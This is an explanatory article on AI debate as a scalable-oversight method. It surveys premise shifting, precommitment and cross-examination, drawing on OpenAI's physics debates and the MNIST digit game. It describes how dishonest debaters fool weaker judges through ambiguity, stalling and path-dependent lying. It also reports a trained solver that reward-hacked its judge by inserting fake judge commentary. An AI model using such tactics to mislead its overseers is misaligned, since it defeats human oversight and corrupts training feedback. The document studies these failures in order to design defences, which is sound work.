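# Cross-examination and commitment tracking against premise shifting in AI debate

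## What AI debate is and what it means to shift a premise

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than whoever checks their work. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls it one of the primary approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate training feedback on work too complicated for a human to assess directly.

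The judge usually cannot check a whole argument and has to rely on each debater to expose the other's false steps. This works only if each step keeps its meaning once stated. In premise shifting, a debater quietly changes what an earlier premise meant because the new version is easier to defend. A judge who misses the change can reward a false answer.

### The game

In the 2018 version, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting the other's false claim pass. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind scored each debate by asking a judge model for eight separate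 verdicts. If six of the eight favour one side, that side receives 0.75 and its opponent 0.25.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the choice of a holiday. Asked for the best destination, Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that might change the judge's mind, and resigns.

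In this version, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters often assign the sides instead, with an honest debater who truthfully defends the correct answer and a dishonest debater who defends a worse answer by any means.

Debate rests on the hope that, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar's story has to fit every fact the opponent might raise, so the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues treated this as something to test, and the results so far are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, with three short turns each. Human judges without expertise picked the correct statement 41.3% of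 the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. Hearing a single adviser argue for one answer did not help them. Weaker models acting as judges saw no comparable gain in most settings. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. These results give the hope some support when the judge is human, though the human judges still chose wrongly in more than two out of five debates.

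### Training a model or improving an answer

In the original proposal, the judge's verdict is a training signal, and reinforcement learning adjusts the debaters towards whatever wins. Irving and colleagues note that the finished model can then answer questions without a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also describes debate as a way to assign rewards to answers when the judge is weaker than the model that wrote them.

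Kenton and colleagues trained models this way on competition-style mathematics. One model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them, and a weaker, fixed model judged whether the final answer was right. When they trained the solver without a critic, it learned to fool the judge. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, and it began inserting text made to look like the judge's own commentary. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. The researchers had to cap the length of the critiques to get these results, because without a cap the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length.

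Multi-agent debate, introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), is a different practice with a similar name. Several models discuss a question to reach a better answer. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. Each model answers alone, reads the others' answers, and keeps or revises its own. After a few rounds, a majority vote decides the final answer. The procedure involves no judge to persuade and no training. In their tests, 23 small models averaged 69.9% alone on a test of academic knowledge and 76.5% after discussion, but a vote over nine independent answers gave 76.8%, so discussion did no better than extra attempts.

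Discussion and the training game treat a change of mind in opposite ways. Discussion is meant to let participants revise their answers, and Ferreira and colleagues found that revisions repaired more answers than they spoiled. In the training game, a revision can lose the debate. In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, Alice proposes Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice replies, "Wait, no...Hawaii!" They argue that Bob should then win because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. They admit that this would be unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk. Their reasoning concerns the end point of training, where both debaters already use the best arguments available and a debater with a better answer would have opened with it. Real models stop short of that point, so they will sometimes find the better answer late.

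### One branch of a large tree

A debate about anything complicated needs some way of getting down to a point that the judge can check. Recursion does this by making one disputed sub-claim the subject of the next round. Irving and colleagues use the counting of prime numbers as their example, and it works just as well with small figures. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose that Alice says 26, and has to back the figure with a count for each half of the range:

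- 26 primes from 1 to 100 (false, there are 25)
  - 15 primes from 1 to 50 (true)
  - 11 primes from 51 to 100 (false, there are 10)
    - 6 primes from 51 to 75 (true)
    - 5 primes from 76 to 100 (false, there are 4)

If the total is wrong and the halves add up to it, at least one half must also be wrong. Bob names a wrong half and Alice splits it again, so each round narrows the range that contains the error. Five more rounds after the last line above can bring them to a single number, say 99, which Alice must claim is prime. The judge sees that 99 is 9 times 11, and Alice loses. The judge only has to add some small numbers and check one of them. A range of a million numbers would take about twenty rounds.

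A branch is the line of sub-claims that a debate follows. The judge sees only one because the tree roughly doubles at every level and soon becomes too large to check in full. The judge can still learn about the rest of the tree from that branch because Bob, the opponent, chose it. He steers the debate toward any lie he can find, so a claim that survives has withstood his best attack. Irving and colleagues compare this to the game of Go, where an amateur who can't tell which moves are good can still learn something about two professionals by seeing who wins. The scheme also needs a rule, which competitive debaters would find odd, that showing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments is enough to win, even if several others go unanswered.

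All this depends on Alice giving the counts for both halves before Bob chooses. Suppose she could wait until after he chose. If Bob opens the upper half, Alice says it holds 10 primes and the lower half 16. If he opens the lower half, she says it holds 15 and the upper half 11. She always puts the extra prime in the half that nobody will examine, so every count the judge checks is correct and the debate never exposes her false total of 26. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this path-dependent lying, in which a debater claims that a proposition is true on one path through the tree and false on another. An honest debater can't do this, because the true counts are the same on every path.

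A dishonest debater using ordinary language can mislead with a phrase that has two meanings, without withholding anything. OpenAI's researchers found this when they had people play the debaters.

### What counts as shifting a premise

An estate agent tells a buyer that the station is ten minutes away, so the buyer won't need a car. The buyer has walked it and says it took half an hour. "Ten minutes by car, of course," says the agent. The premise is now true, but it no longer supports the conclusion, because someone who drives to the station needs a car. If it meant ten minutes on foot, it would support the conclusion but be false. The agent relied on the walking time to reach the conclusion, then switched to the driving time when the buyer challenged the premise.

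Premise shifting means changing the content or meaning of an earlier premise, without saying so, because the new version is more convenient. It is hard to establish that a language model had this motive, but whatever the motive, reinforcement learning will produce more premise shifting if it wins debates.

If the agent had replied that it depends what you call a walk, and then changed the subject to the kitchen, that would have been evasion. The premise would not have changed, but the buyer would have had no definite version of it to argue with. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's account of OpenAI's debates between people, lists evasiveness and ambiguity as separate problems with separate remedies. They gave the debate a fixed structure of claims and objections to counter evasiveness. That structure does little to stop a debater who answers every question promptly but means something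 different each time.

An honest revision is an open change of position prompted by a discovered error, a better argument or new evidence. The agent might say, "I told you ten minutes on foot. I've just looked at the map and it's thirty, so you'll probably want a car." The premise has changed as much as in the dishonest case, but the buyer knows it changed, and the agent has dropped the conclusion that rested on it.

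A retraction is narrower. The speaker openly withdraws one of their own claims and need not replace it, as in "Leave the station out of it, I'm not sure how far it is." In a concession, the speaker accepts a point from the other side. If the buyer objects that the road has no pavement, the agent can concede this and still maintain that the walk takes ten minutes. A concession forces a retraction when it contradicts something the speaker said earlier.

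Clarifying a vague phrase is the hardest of these to tell apart from a shift. Suppose the agent says that the flat is near the station, the buyer asks how near, and the agent says ten minutes on foot. If the agent meant that all along, the answer is a legitimate clarification. But a speaker can use "what I meant was" to introduce either a clarification or a shift, and the two can look identical in a transcript. They differ in what the speaker would have said in other circumstances. Someone who is clarifying would give the same answer before an objection as after it, whichever part of the argument is under attack.

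Cross-examination in AI debate means restoring the debater to the point at which it made a statement, removing everything that came later, and asking what the statement meant. This is possible because a model, unlike a person, can be returned to an earlier state. The courtroom sense of the word is misleading here, because a witness in court remembers the earlier questions and may guess where the next one leads. The witness in an AI debate is an earlier copy of the debater, which does not know which branch the debate later followed.

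### Stopping the shift and sparing the correction

Any remedy for premise shifting has to address both how to stop a debater from silently changing a premise and how the same rule affects a debater that openly changes one for a good reason.

The simplest remedy is to tell debaters not to shift premises. Carro and colleagues instructed theirs to keep to one coherent line of reasoning, partly so that they could not exploit ambiguous wording. That may be enough in an experiment that involves no training, but a result from Kenton and colleagues suggests that instructions are a much weaker safeguard during training. They told their critic to confirm any correct solution, but rewarded it only for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic instructed to attack. Training would put the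 same pressure on an instruction not to shift premises whenever shifting won debates. The more serious proposals therefore change the rules or the reward. They require debaters to state an answer in advance, allow questions to a saved copy of a debater, keep a public record of debaters' commitments, or score debaters on consistency between rounds.

The critic's lost habit of conceding is also relevant to the second question. No consistency rule bound the critic, and the incentive to win was enough to make it stop admitting that the other side was right. Rules that hold debaters to their earlier statements could discourage concessions further, but honest debaters sometimes need to change what they said. Barnes and Christiano give the example of an honest argument about floating icebergs with one weak step. If the debate focused on that step, the honest side would probably lose, even though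 its overall answer was correct. It would need to go back and rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces acting on the ice.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues considered getting around this problem by treating each step of the debate as the work of a separate agent. An agent speaking at the seventh step would then have no reason to defend a lie or an honest mistake made at the second. But the judge would have to grade individual statements during the debate, which may be much harder than deciding who won overall.

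Consistency alone is also weak evidence of honesty. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had models discuss 50 opinion questions and found that they ended on the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons, even though some of them voiced plenty of disagreement along the way. A rule that rewarded debaters only for keeping their position would have given these models nearly full marks. Qian points out that on questions like these, staying consistent is not necessarily correct and changing position is not necessarily an error.

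## How dishonest debaters shifted premises in OpenAI's human debates

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with human experts in place of the AI debaters and people who knew less about the subject as judges. In their report, *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist can get away with lazy or wrong answers as long as they sound right. The team reasoned that if no set of rules could get honest answers from a human expert in this position, it would probably be hard to get them from a superhuman model.

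In each debate, an honest expert argued against a dishonest one, and the judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose an answer. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time, because a narrow advantage for the honest expert would not show that the rules themselves worked against a liar.

### The puzzles and the judges

The questions came from Epstein's *Thinking Physics* (1979), a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but that most people get wrong. The team had also tried reading questions, in which the debaters know a whole text and the judge sees only a few quotations. They chose physics partly because the judge has to deal with unfamiliar concepts, as anyone supervising a very capable AI would.

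Some puzzles were unsuitable for debate. In one, videos showed what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could explain why, and the team didn't expect debate to work without an explanation to argue about. In other cases, the team tried to build a dishonest argument and found that the question was vague enough to allow a reasonable case for the "wrong" answer. Barnes and Christiano later added a person whose only job was to tell debaters what the question meant. That person never saw the debate and couldn't resolve vague phrases that the debaters introduced themselves.

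Many of the team's examples come from a puzzle Epstein calls "Three Bergs". Three icebergs float in bathtubs filled to the brim. Berg A contains a large air bubble, berg W contains some unfrozen water, and berg S contains a railway spike. When they melt, tubs A and W stay exactly full and the level in tub S falls.

A floating object displaces its own weight of water, as the University of Illinois Physics Van's *Floating Ice* (2007) explains. Melting doesn't change the ice's weight, so the meltwater exactly fills the space the ice took up below the surface. Epstein deals with the air bubble by imagining it moved to the top of the berg and pierced, which leaves an ordinary iceberg of the same weight with a hollow in it. The spike is different because it sinks once the melting ice releases it.

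A careful reader can follow this and still get it wrong. In *Icebergs in Baths*, on a physics forum, the user neorich objected that the air in the bubble must weigh something, so it would displace a little water and the level should drop when the air escapes. Another user replied that the level would drop only if the air in the bubble weighed more than the same volume of air outside. OpenAI's judges had ten minutes to sort out questions like this one while an expert tried to mislead them.

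At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and the team showed the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The team planned to collect many verdicts and compare them with those of judges who had read nothing and judges who had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The workers rushed, but the debates didn't work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour and could question the debaters.

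So the team dropped the statistical comparisons and worked mostly among themselves. They ran debates, identified what had gone wrong, changed the rules and tried again. This was fast, and the failures were easy to find. But as a result, their evidence is mainly worked cases, and in at least one Barnes played both sides. The cases show which tricks a skilled person can use, but not how often each would fool an outside judge.

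The team later went back to outside judges. In August 2020, Barnes advertised for people good at deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Screened judges from Mechanical Turk would have five minutes to decide the final round. By the end of that year, Barnes and Christiano were accepting only judges who correctly answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement kept out people who could have solved the puzzles by themselves.

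### Slipping away in free text

In free-text debates, honest debaters often couldn't keep the argument on the faulty step. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or complained that they were too vague to answer.

In one debate about the icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly and its density varied. An air bubble is an extreme case of uneven density, so a plain yes would have come close to conceding the point. The dishonest debater asked, "What do you mean by the density varying?" and then raised a new question about why the honest answer was the same for bergs A and W when their densities differed. Barnes and colleagues interpret this as stalling and trying to take control of the debate.

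After a few exchanges like that, judges struggled to keep track of which objections still needed an answer. Debaters often ended up repeating slightly different versions of their most persuasive point.

Some dishonest debaters took control earlier, by choosing how to break the problem down. Each of their claims could be true even though the breakdown led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only criticize this breakdown than when they presented their own case and made the opponent attack it. Barnes and Christiano later let debaters argue directly about which answer the claims in a round, taken together, supported.

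Barnes thought the problem went deeper than the judges' reading comprehension. In a 2021 podcast interview with Filan, Barnes described listening to two physicists discuss a problem you don't understand, each insisting that the other has made a mistake. You can't tell which alleged mistake to look into, however closely you listen. The physicists do know, so the rules need a way to use their knowledge to decide where the debate goes next.

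Debates between people don't always go this badly. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about later experiments, describes debates between competitive debaters from New York University. Judges did significantly better with these debates than with consultancy, in which they hear from only one adviser. The judges hadn't read the story that the questions were about, so they were missing facts, which a debate can probably make up for more easily than missing concepts.

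### Forcing the debate into rounds

The OpenAI team's first remedy was to replace free text with structured rounds, using recursion to narrow the debate. By the end of 2019, a round worked like this:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four claims, and the argument and the position it supports must fit into 250 characters.
2. Both then object to the other's argument, again at the same time and with 250 characters for all their objections. They can object to a single claim or to the way the claims fit together.
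3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round. One debater defends the original claim and the other defends the objection to it.
5. The debate stops when no challenged objection remains or when it reaches a fixed depth. The judge decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection added or without it. Whoever wins this round wins the whole debate.

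Under these rules, a debater could no longer ignore an objection. Both sides had to build their own case as well as attack the other's, and neither could gain by speaking first or last.

In its early tests, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, so that the rules would have to work under unfavourable conditions. Barnes and Christiano later deducted a small part of a debater's score for making that choice. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who knows where the error is can accept several deductions, because exposing the error recovers the lost points, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points and never finds an error. This assumes that the honest debater can find the error, which an obfuscated argument prevents.

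The rules also let an honest debater who had forgotten a condition concede the objection and continue with the amended argument, without immediately losing. But it was hard to say what a judge should learn from a concession. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has reason to raise any objection with a better than 10% chance of succeeding. An honest debater has reason to challenge that objection only if doing so offers better odds than conceding. Either side may therefore concede for tactical reasons, and Barnes and colleagues admitted that their advice to judges on this point was probably wrong.

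### One phrase, two meanings

Recursion narrowed the debate to a small claim, as intended, but it also separated that claim from the surrounding argument. A debater then had 250 characters to explain a concept that might be new to the judge. Many short descriptions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater could wait to see which meaning would be most useful.

Barnes and colleagues give a simple example with prime numbers. A dishonest debater says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". The second count is correct only if "between" includes 5, so that the two primes are 5 and 7. But the first count already includes 5, so the counts can be added only if "between" excludes it, and then the second range contains only one prime, 7.

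The general form is an argument that X is true and that X implies Y, and therefore that Y is true. X is a phrase with at least two reasonable meanings, X1 and X2:

| Meaning of X | Is it true? | Does it imply Y? |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | Yes | No |
| X2 | No | Yes |

The argument needs a single meaning of X that is true and also implies Y, and no such meaning exists. The dishonest debater gets around this by stating X without saying which meaning applies. The honest debater then has to choose which step to attack. If they attack the truth of X, the dishonest debater says that X always meant X1, which is true. If they attack the step from X to Y, the dishonest debater says that X meant X2, which does imply Y.

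As with Alice's prime counts, the trick works only if the dishonest debater can wait to see what the opponent challenges before settling on X1 or X2. A debater who had to choose first would lose either way, because Y doesn't follow from X1 and X2 is false.

### The iceberg's displacement

In the physics debates, a dishonest debater used this trick to argue that the tub containing berg A would overflow. The debater claimed that once the air escapes, the iceberg sits lower in the water and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. Here, X is "the iceberg's displacement increases" and Y is "the water spills over".

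Suppose the berg contains 900 kilograms of ice, which takes up about 1,000 litres, and a 50-litre bubble that lies entirely below the waterline. The weight of the air is negligible. To float, the berg has to displace 900 kilograms of water, or 900 litres. The bubble then opens underwater, the air escapes and water from the tub takes its place.

| Volume below the waterline | With the air inside | After the air escapes |
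|---|---|---|
| Ice | 850 litres | 900 litres |
| Air | 50 litres | 0 litres |
| Ice and air together | 900 litres | 900 litres |

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases from 850 to 900 litres, but the extra ice below the surface only makes up for the air that has gone, so the water level doesn't change. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air inside it, an increase in its displacement would make the tub overflow, but that displacement stays at 900 litres.

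If the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater can correctly reply that more ice is now underwater. If the honest debater instead disputes that the water would spill, the dishonest debater can correctly reply that pushing more water aside must raise the level. Each reply is sensible if the judge considers it alone.

The judge will usually consider it alone, because recursion follows only one branch. In any one debate, the dishonest debater may have to define "the iceberg" only once, so the transcript need not contain two conflicting definitions. Instead, the debater's late definition conflicts with the meaning that the opening argument needed. As Barnes told Filan, a judge who sees the phrase in one context can easily miss that it would have meant something else in another.

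Barnes and colleagues compare the trick to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, named after a type of medieval castle whose defenders could retreat from an open courtyard (the bailey) to a fortified mound (the motte). Someone who commits the fallacy makes a bold claim (here, X2), retreats to a modest one (X1) when challenged, and returns to the bold claim when the challenge has passed.

The comparison is imperfect because, while the modest claim is always safer in an ordinary argument, the bold claim is safer in a recursive debate whenever the opponent attacks the step from X to Y. Nobody is then asking whether the bold claim is true. The iceberg debater can say that "displacement" includes the air and wait for the round to end. Debaters also have less need to move back and forth between the two claims, which often reveals the fallacy in ordinary conversation.

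### Why the judge can't just punish vagueness

Making anyone who uses an ambiguous phrase lose would also punish honest debaters, who have the same 250 characters and the same unfamiliar concepts to explain, and will inevitably say ambiguous things too. The rule would also help the dishonest side, because debaters who had already pretended not to understand clear questions would have even more reason to call an honest statement unclear.

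"Displacement" is a difficult word even when everyone is honest. Epstein asks whether a 100-ton battleship could float in a close-fitting bathtub with only 100 pounds of water around it. It could, because displacement here means the amount of water that would fill the hull up to the waterline, and that water never has to be in the tub. Many people conclude that the ship can't float because they think it must displace 100 tons of water and the tub doesn't have that much. Epstein uses the puzzle to warn against thinking in words instead of pictures.

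The honest debater could point out the double meaning to the judge. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the debater explains that the opponent first used the phrase as if the total amount of displaced water increased, but now defends only an increase in the displacement due to the ice. This explanation takes about 220 characters, which is most of a round's allowance, and the judge has to remember an earlier round to compare it with the present one. The team found that explanations like this didn't work reliably, even though volume and displacement are fairly easy concepts, and they expected the problem to be worse in harder subjects.

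Asking the dishonest debater for a definition is simpler, and it might be enough if the phrase had only two possible meanings and the honest debater asked before choosing which step to attack. Otherwise, the dishonest debater could fit the definition to that choice. "The displacement due to the iceberg" has more than two meanings, though. It can refer to the volume of ice below the waterline or to the water displaced by the weight of the ice. "Weight" can mean mass times gravity, or that force minus the slight lift from the surrounding air, which the forum user who worried about the weight of the bubble had overlooked. "Displacement" might even refer to displaced air.

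Each definition can bring in another term that needs defining, and the judge has to read every definition. If the judge runs out of time while a term still has two useful meanings, the dishonest debater can choose between them. Barnes and colleagues therefore moved these questions out of the main debate and put them to a copy of the debater that didn't know which step was being challenged.

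## Fixing the answer before the argument starts

The tricks with the primes and the icebergs both depend on choosing late. Precommitment limits that freedom by making debaters state an answer before play begins and keep it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues measured how much this disadvantages a liar, using a game simple enough for a computer to search for the best moves on both sides.

### The digit game

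The game uses MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Both debaters see the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, starts with no pixels. The debaters take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge has four or six. They can't lie about a pixel, and they can reveal only pixels that contain part of the digit. One debater tries to lead the judge to the true digit and the other to a wrong one.

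In an example from Irving and colleagues, the image is a 5 and Alice wants to convince the judge that it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom. Bob, who is honest, reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s are blank. After six pixels, the judge correctly decides on 5.

The researchers trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels and then left it fixed. It named the right digit 48.2% of the time from four random pixels and 59.4% from six. The debaters had no training. Before each move, a program explored 10,000 possible continuations, used the judge to score their outcomes, and played the pixel it had explored most. The debaters could therefore test their arguments on the judge before making them, which nobody can do with a human judge.

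The game had two versions. Without precommitment, the judge picks the likeliest of the ten digits after the last pixel is revealed, and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit. With precommitment, the liar names a wrong digit before any pixel is revealed, and the judge decides only whether that digit or the true one is likelier. Because the liar could choose the most promising lie, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies won.

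### What a flexible lie is worth

The honest debater won this share of the games:

| Pixels | First to move | Without precommitment | With precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Precommitment, which requires the liar to name a digit in advance, cut the liar's average win rate by more than half, from 40.3% to 14.8% with four pixels and from 25.6% to 11.1% with six.

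The comparison isolates this effect well because both versions use the same judge, kind of evidence and search method. In both, the liar wins when a wrong digit ends up with a higher score than the true one. They differ in whether the liar must choose the wrong digit before the first pixel or can leave the choice open until the last.

Any lie that wins when declared in advance would also win undeclared, because the liar could pick the same digit privately and play the same moves. So with perfect play, the two versions differ only on images where the liar can always get the judge to pick some wrong digit but can't guarantee any particular one. With four pixels, that is about a quarter of all images.

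In noughts and crosses, a player with two open lines wins because the opponent can block only one. If the player had to announce which line they would complete, the opponent would block it. Declaring a digit likewise restricts the liar and tells the honest debater what to argue against. A digit recorded but kept secret would still restrict the liar but give the honest debater no help. The researchers didn't test that version, so their figures combine the two effects.

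The researchers had to correct for luck, because the search is partly random and a liar who gets nine games per image has nine chances to benefit from a bad move by the honest debater. They played each lie three times with different random seeds and averaged the results before taking the liar's best. Without the averaging, the honest debater would have won 83.8% of the time with four pixels and 87.7% with six. The averaging changes each figure by less than one and a half points, far less than the effect of precommitment.

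Moving second is an advantage in this game. Irving and colleagues explain that if the first player had a winning strategy, the second could copy it by ignoring the opponent's latest move. Without precommitment, the honest debater did better moving second than first, by 17.4 points with four pixels and 14.1 points with six. With precommitment, the difference was about three points in both cases, probably because the last pixel helps a liar most when the liar can still choose among several digits.

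*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) suggests using this difference as a warning sign. If swapping the order of the speakers changes the result a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. The game also does much better on this test with precommitment.

### A stronger baseline and a side effect

Irving and colleagues also reported that a judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% without debate to 88.9% with it. That comparison overstates the benefit of debate. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* repeats the experiment with images divided into 36 cells, of which the judge sees four. One random selection of four cells gave the judge 60.6% accuracy on MNIST. Averaging its verdicts over all 58,905 possible selections gave 93.5%, without any debaters. When two perfect debaters played before the same judge, the first debater chose to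 defend the right digit about 95.3% of the time. Most of the improvement over a single random selection was therefore available without an argument. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two versions of the 2018 game, because both used the same judge and neither depends on the random baseline.

The newer experiment also showed a problem with making both debaters commit early. In 2018, the debaters always disagreed because the researchers had assigned one to lie. In the later version, the second debater could name the same digit as the first, and did so when no rival digit could win. That guaranteed a draw, so neither debater had any reason to care which cells the judge saw. When each side revealed two cells at once, the first debater named the right digit 93.8% of the time, but a judge who saw only the cells did so 58.4% of the time, about as often as with random cells.

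*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* proposes that the second debater should name a digit only after both sides have revealed all their cells. Under this rule, the judge's accuracy rose to 87.8%, but the first debater named the right digit less often, in 88.1% of cases. Some loss is expected because the rule gives a second debater who faces an honest opponent the same freedom as the uncommitted liar of 2018. When the judge could also see which digits the debaters had named, the trade-off almost disappeared, and accuracy was about 94% under either rule.

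### Misleading with true evidence

A liar can sometimes win even after committing to an answer in advance. In the 2018 game with six pixels, the committed liar succeeded mostly by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because the rules didn't let debaters reveal blank pixels, so the honest debater couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

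Kovařík and Carey study a more general version of the game, which they call feature debate. The debaters fix their answers and then take turns revealing true facts. The judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores that the debaters chose which facts to reveal. Giving the true answer is the best strategy if the debate is long enough for one debater to reveal every relevant fact, but the result can be as wrong as possible if the debate is even one round too short.

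Suppose the question is whether all ten fire doors in a building work. They do, but the judge starts out thinking each door is equally likely to work or not. The honest debater has three turns and shows the judge three working doors. The dishonest debater spends three turns talking about the lifts. The judge hasn't seen the other seven doors, so puts the chance that they all work at one in 128. Neither debater has said anything false or changed an answer, yet the judge is almost certain of the wrong conclusion. Kovařík and Carey call questions like this unfair, because one side needs a longer argument than the other.

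Precommitment doesn't stop a liar from stalling either. Suppose a new alarm replaced the building's old one, which someone disconnected last year. The liar mentions the disconnected alarm, and the honest debater has to use a turn to mention the replacement. If the liar has enough misleading facts like this, the debate ends before the honest debater can get back to the doors.

### Committing to a conclusion and committing to premises

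The digit game is a favourable setting for precommitment because it has no premises to reinterpret. A pixel has the same position and brightness whichever digit the liar argues for. Once the liar has named a digit, its only remaining choice is which pixels to reveal.

An argument in words has steps between the evidence and the answer, and a debater who has committed to an answer can still change those steps. Alice, for example, kept her false total of 26 primes throughout and changed only the counts for the two halves. Likewise, the iceberg debater could have committed in advance to saying the tub would overflow and still decided later what "displacement" meant.

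Kovařík and Carey make the same distinction when they discuss how to improve their model. They imagine two debaters arguing over whether an image shows a dog or a cat. One says that a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says that it is a collar on an otherwise white cat. The exchange continues until someone contradicts their own answer or an earlier commitment, or says something specific enough for the judge to check. Precommitment makes it possible to identify when a debater contradicts their answer, but it doesn't establish what else they committed to along the way. Kovařík and Carey think those intermediate commitments are critical to debate, because someone describing the real image should find it easier to stay consistent. Feature debate and the digit game both leave them out, so neither can be used to measure how much it would help to hold a liar to their premises.

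Irving and colleagues came closer with a game for people, which they played only informally. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it, and they may lie. Each can reveal one pixel during the debate, and the pixel is always genuine. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that the top or bottom of the rectangle would then also be green. Bob's explanation has committed him to a claim about another part of the picture, and Alice can eventually reveal a pixel that proves him wrong. The honest player tended to win, and to give the liar a fair chance, the researchers usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information.

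Bob could choose any premises at the start, but each one had consequences in a photograph that both players could see, so a pixel could settle a dispute. The physics debates had no equivalent check. When OpenAI's researchers looked at precommitment in those debates, they found that dishonest debaters could often still interpret a claim however it suited them, keeping its exact words but changing its meaning.

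Experiments with language models still use the rule in its simple form. Carro and colleagues forbade debaters to abandon their assigned statement, and the prompts in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tell a debater to choose a stance before the first argument and defend it to the end. These instructions fix the answer a debater must defend, but the debater can follow them and still change the meaning of a premise.

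Debaters could in principle commit to their premises in advance too. Irving and colleagues allow for answers too long for the judge to read, such as a 100-page report. Each debater fixes the whole text at the start, and the two sides then show the judge only the parts that matter to the dispute. If Alice had committed to her count for every range at the start, she couldn't have moved the extra prime after Bob chose a half.

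But the debater would have had to prepare for every branch the debate might follow. For the primes up to a million, that means about two million counts, of which the judge would see around forty. An argument about icebergs doesn't divide so neatly into parts, so she would have to anticipate every question about every phrase, and write answers in words that might themselves need explaining.

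## Cross-examination of a saved copy of the debater

With cross-examination, the debater doesn't have to write everything down in advance. When a phrase matters, the opponent asks a saved copy of the debater what the phrase meant. The copy can't pick the most convenient meaning, because it has no information about which step came under attack.

Barnes and colleagues say that a conversation with Chelsea Voss inspired the idea. Barnes told Filan that it made their version of debate feel a lot more promising. It is one of the useful things that a model can do and a person can't, which makes AI debate different from the political debates that many people think of, and remember going badly, when they hear about it, as Barnes once did.

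### The rules

Under the rules that the OpenAI team had adopted by the end of 2019, cross-examination works like this:

1. A debater writes an argument, an objection or an answer to an earlier question.
2. The system saves the debater as it is at that moment, directly after writing.
3. Later in the debate, the opponent picks something from that text and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
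4. A copy of the debater, restored to the saved state, answers in at most 200 characters. It sees the question but nothing that happened in between.
5. The opponent can put the same question to several copies, perhaps ten, which can't communicate with one another.
6. The opponent chooses the most useful answer and can show it to the judge together with the question. The transcript names the debater who gave it.

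If the opponent shows the judge an exchange, it replaces the opponent's own argument in that round. The rest of the questioning happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time. This helps when a definition contains further vague terms, because the opponent can question the copy that wrote the definition, then the copy that wrote the resulting answer, and show the judge only the exchange that settles the matter.

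Debaters can also number a passage and refer to it by that number. The judge can trust that the number stands for the exact words, so neither side can misquote the other.

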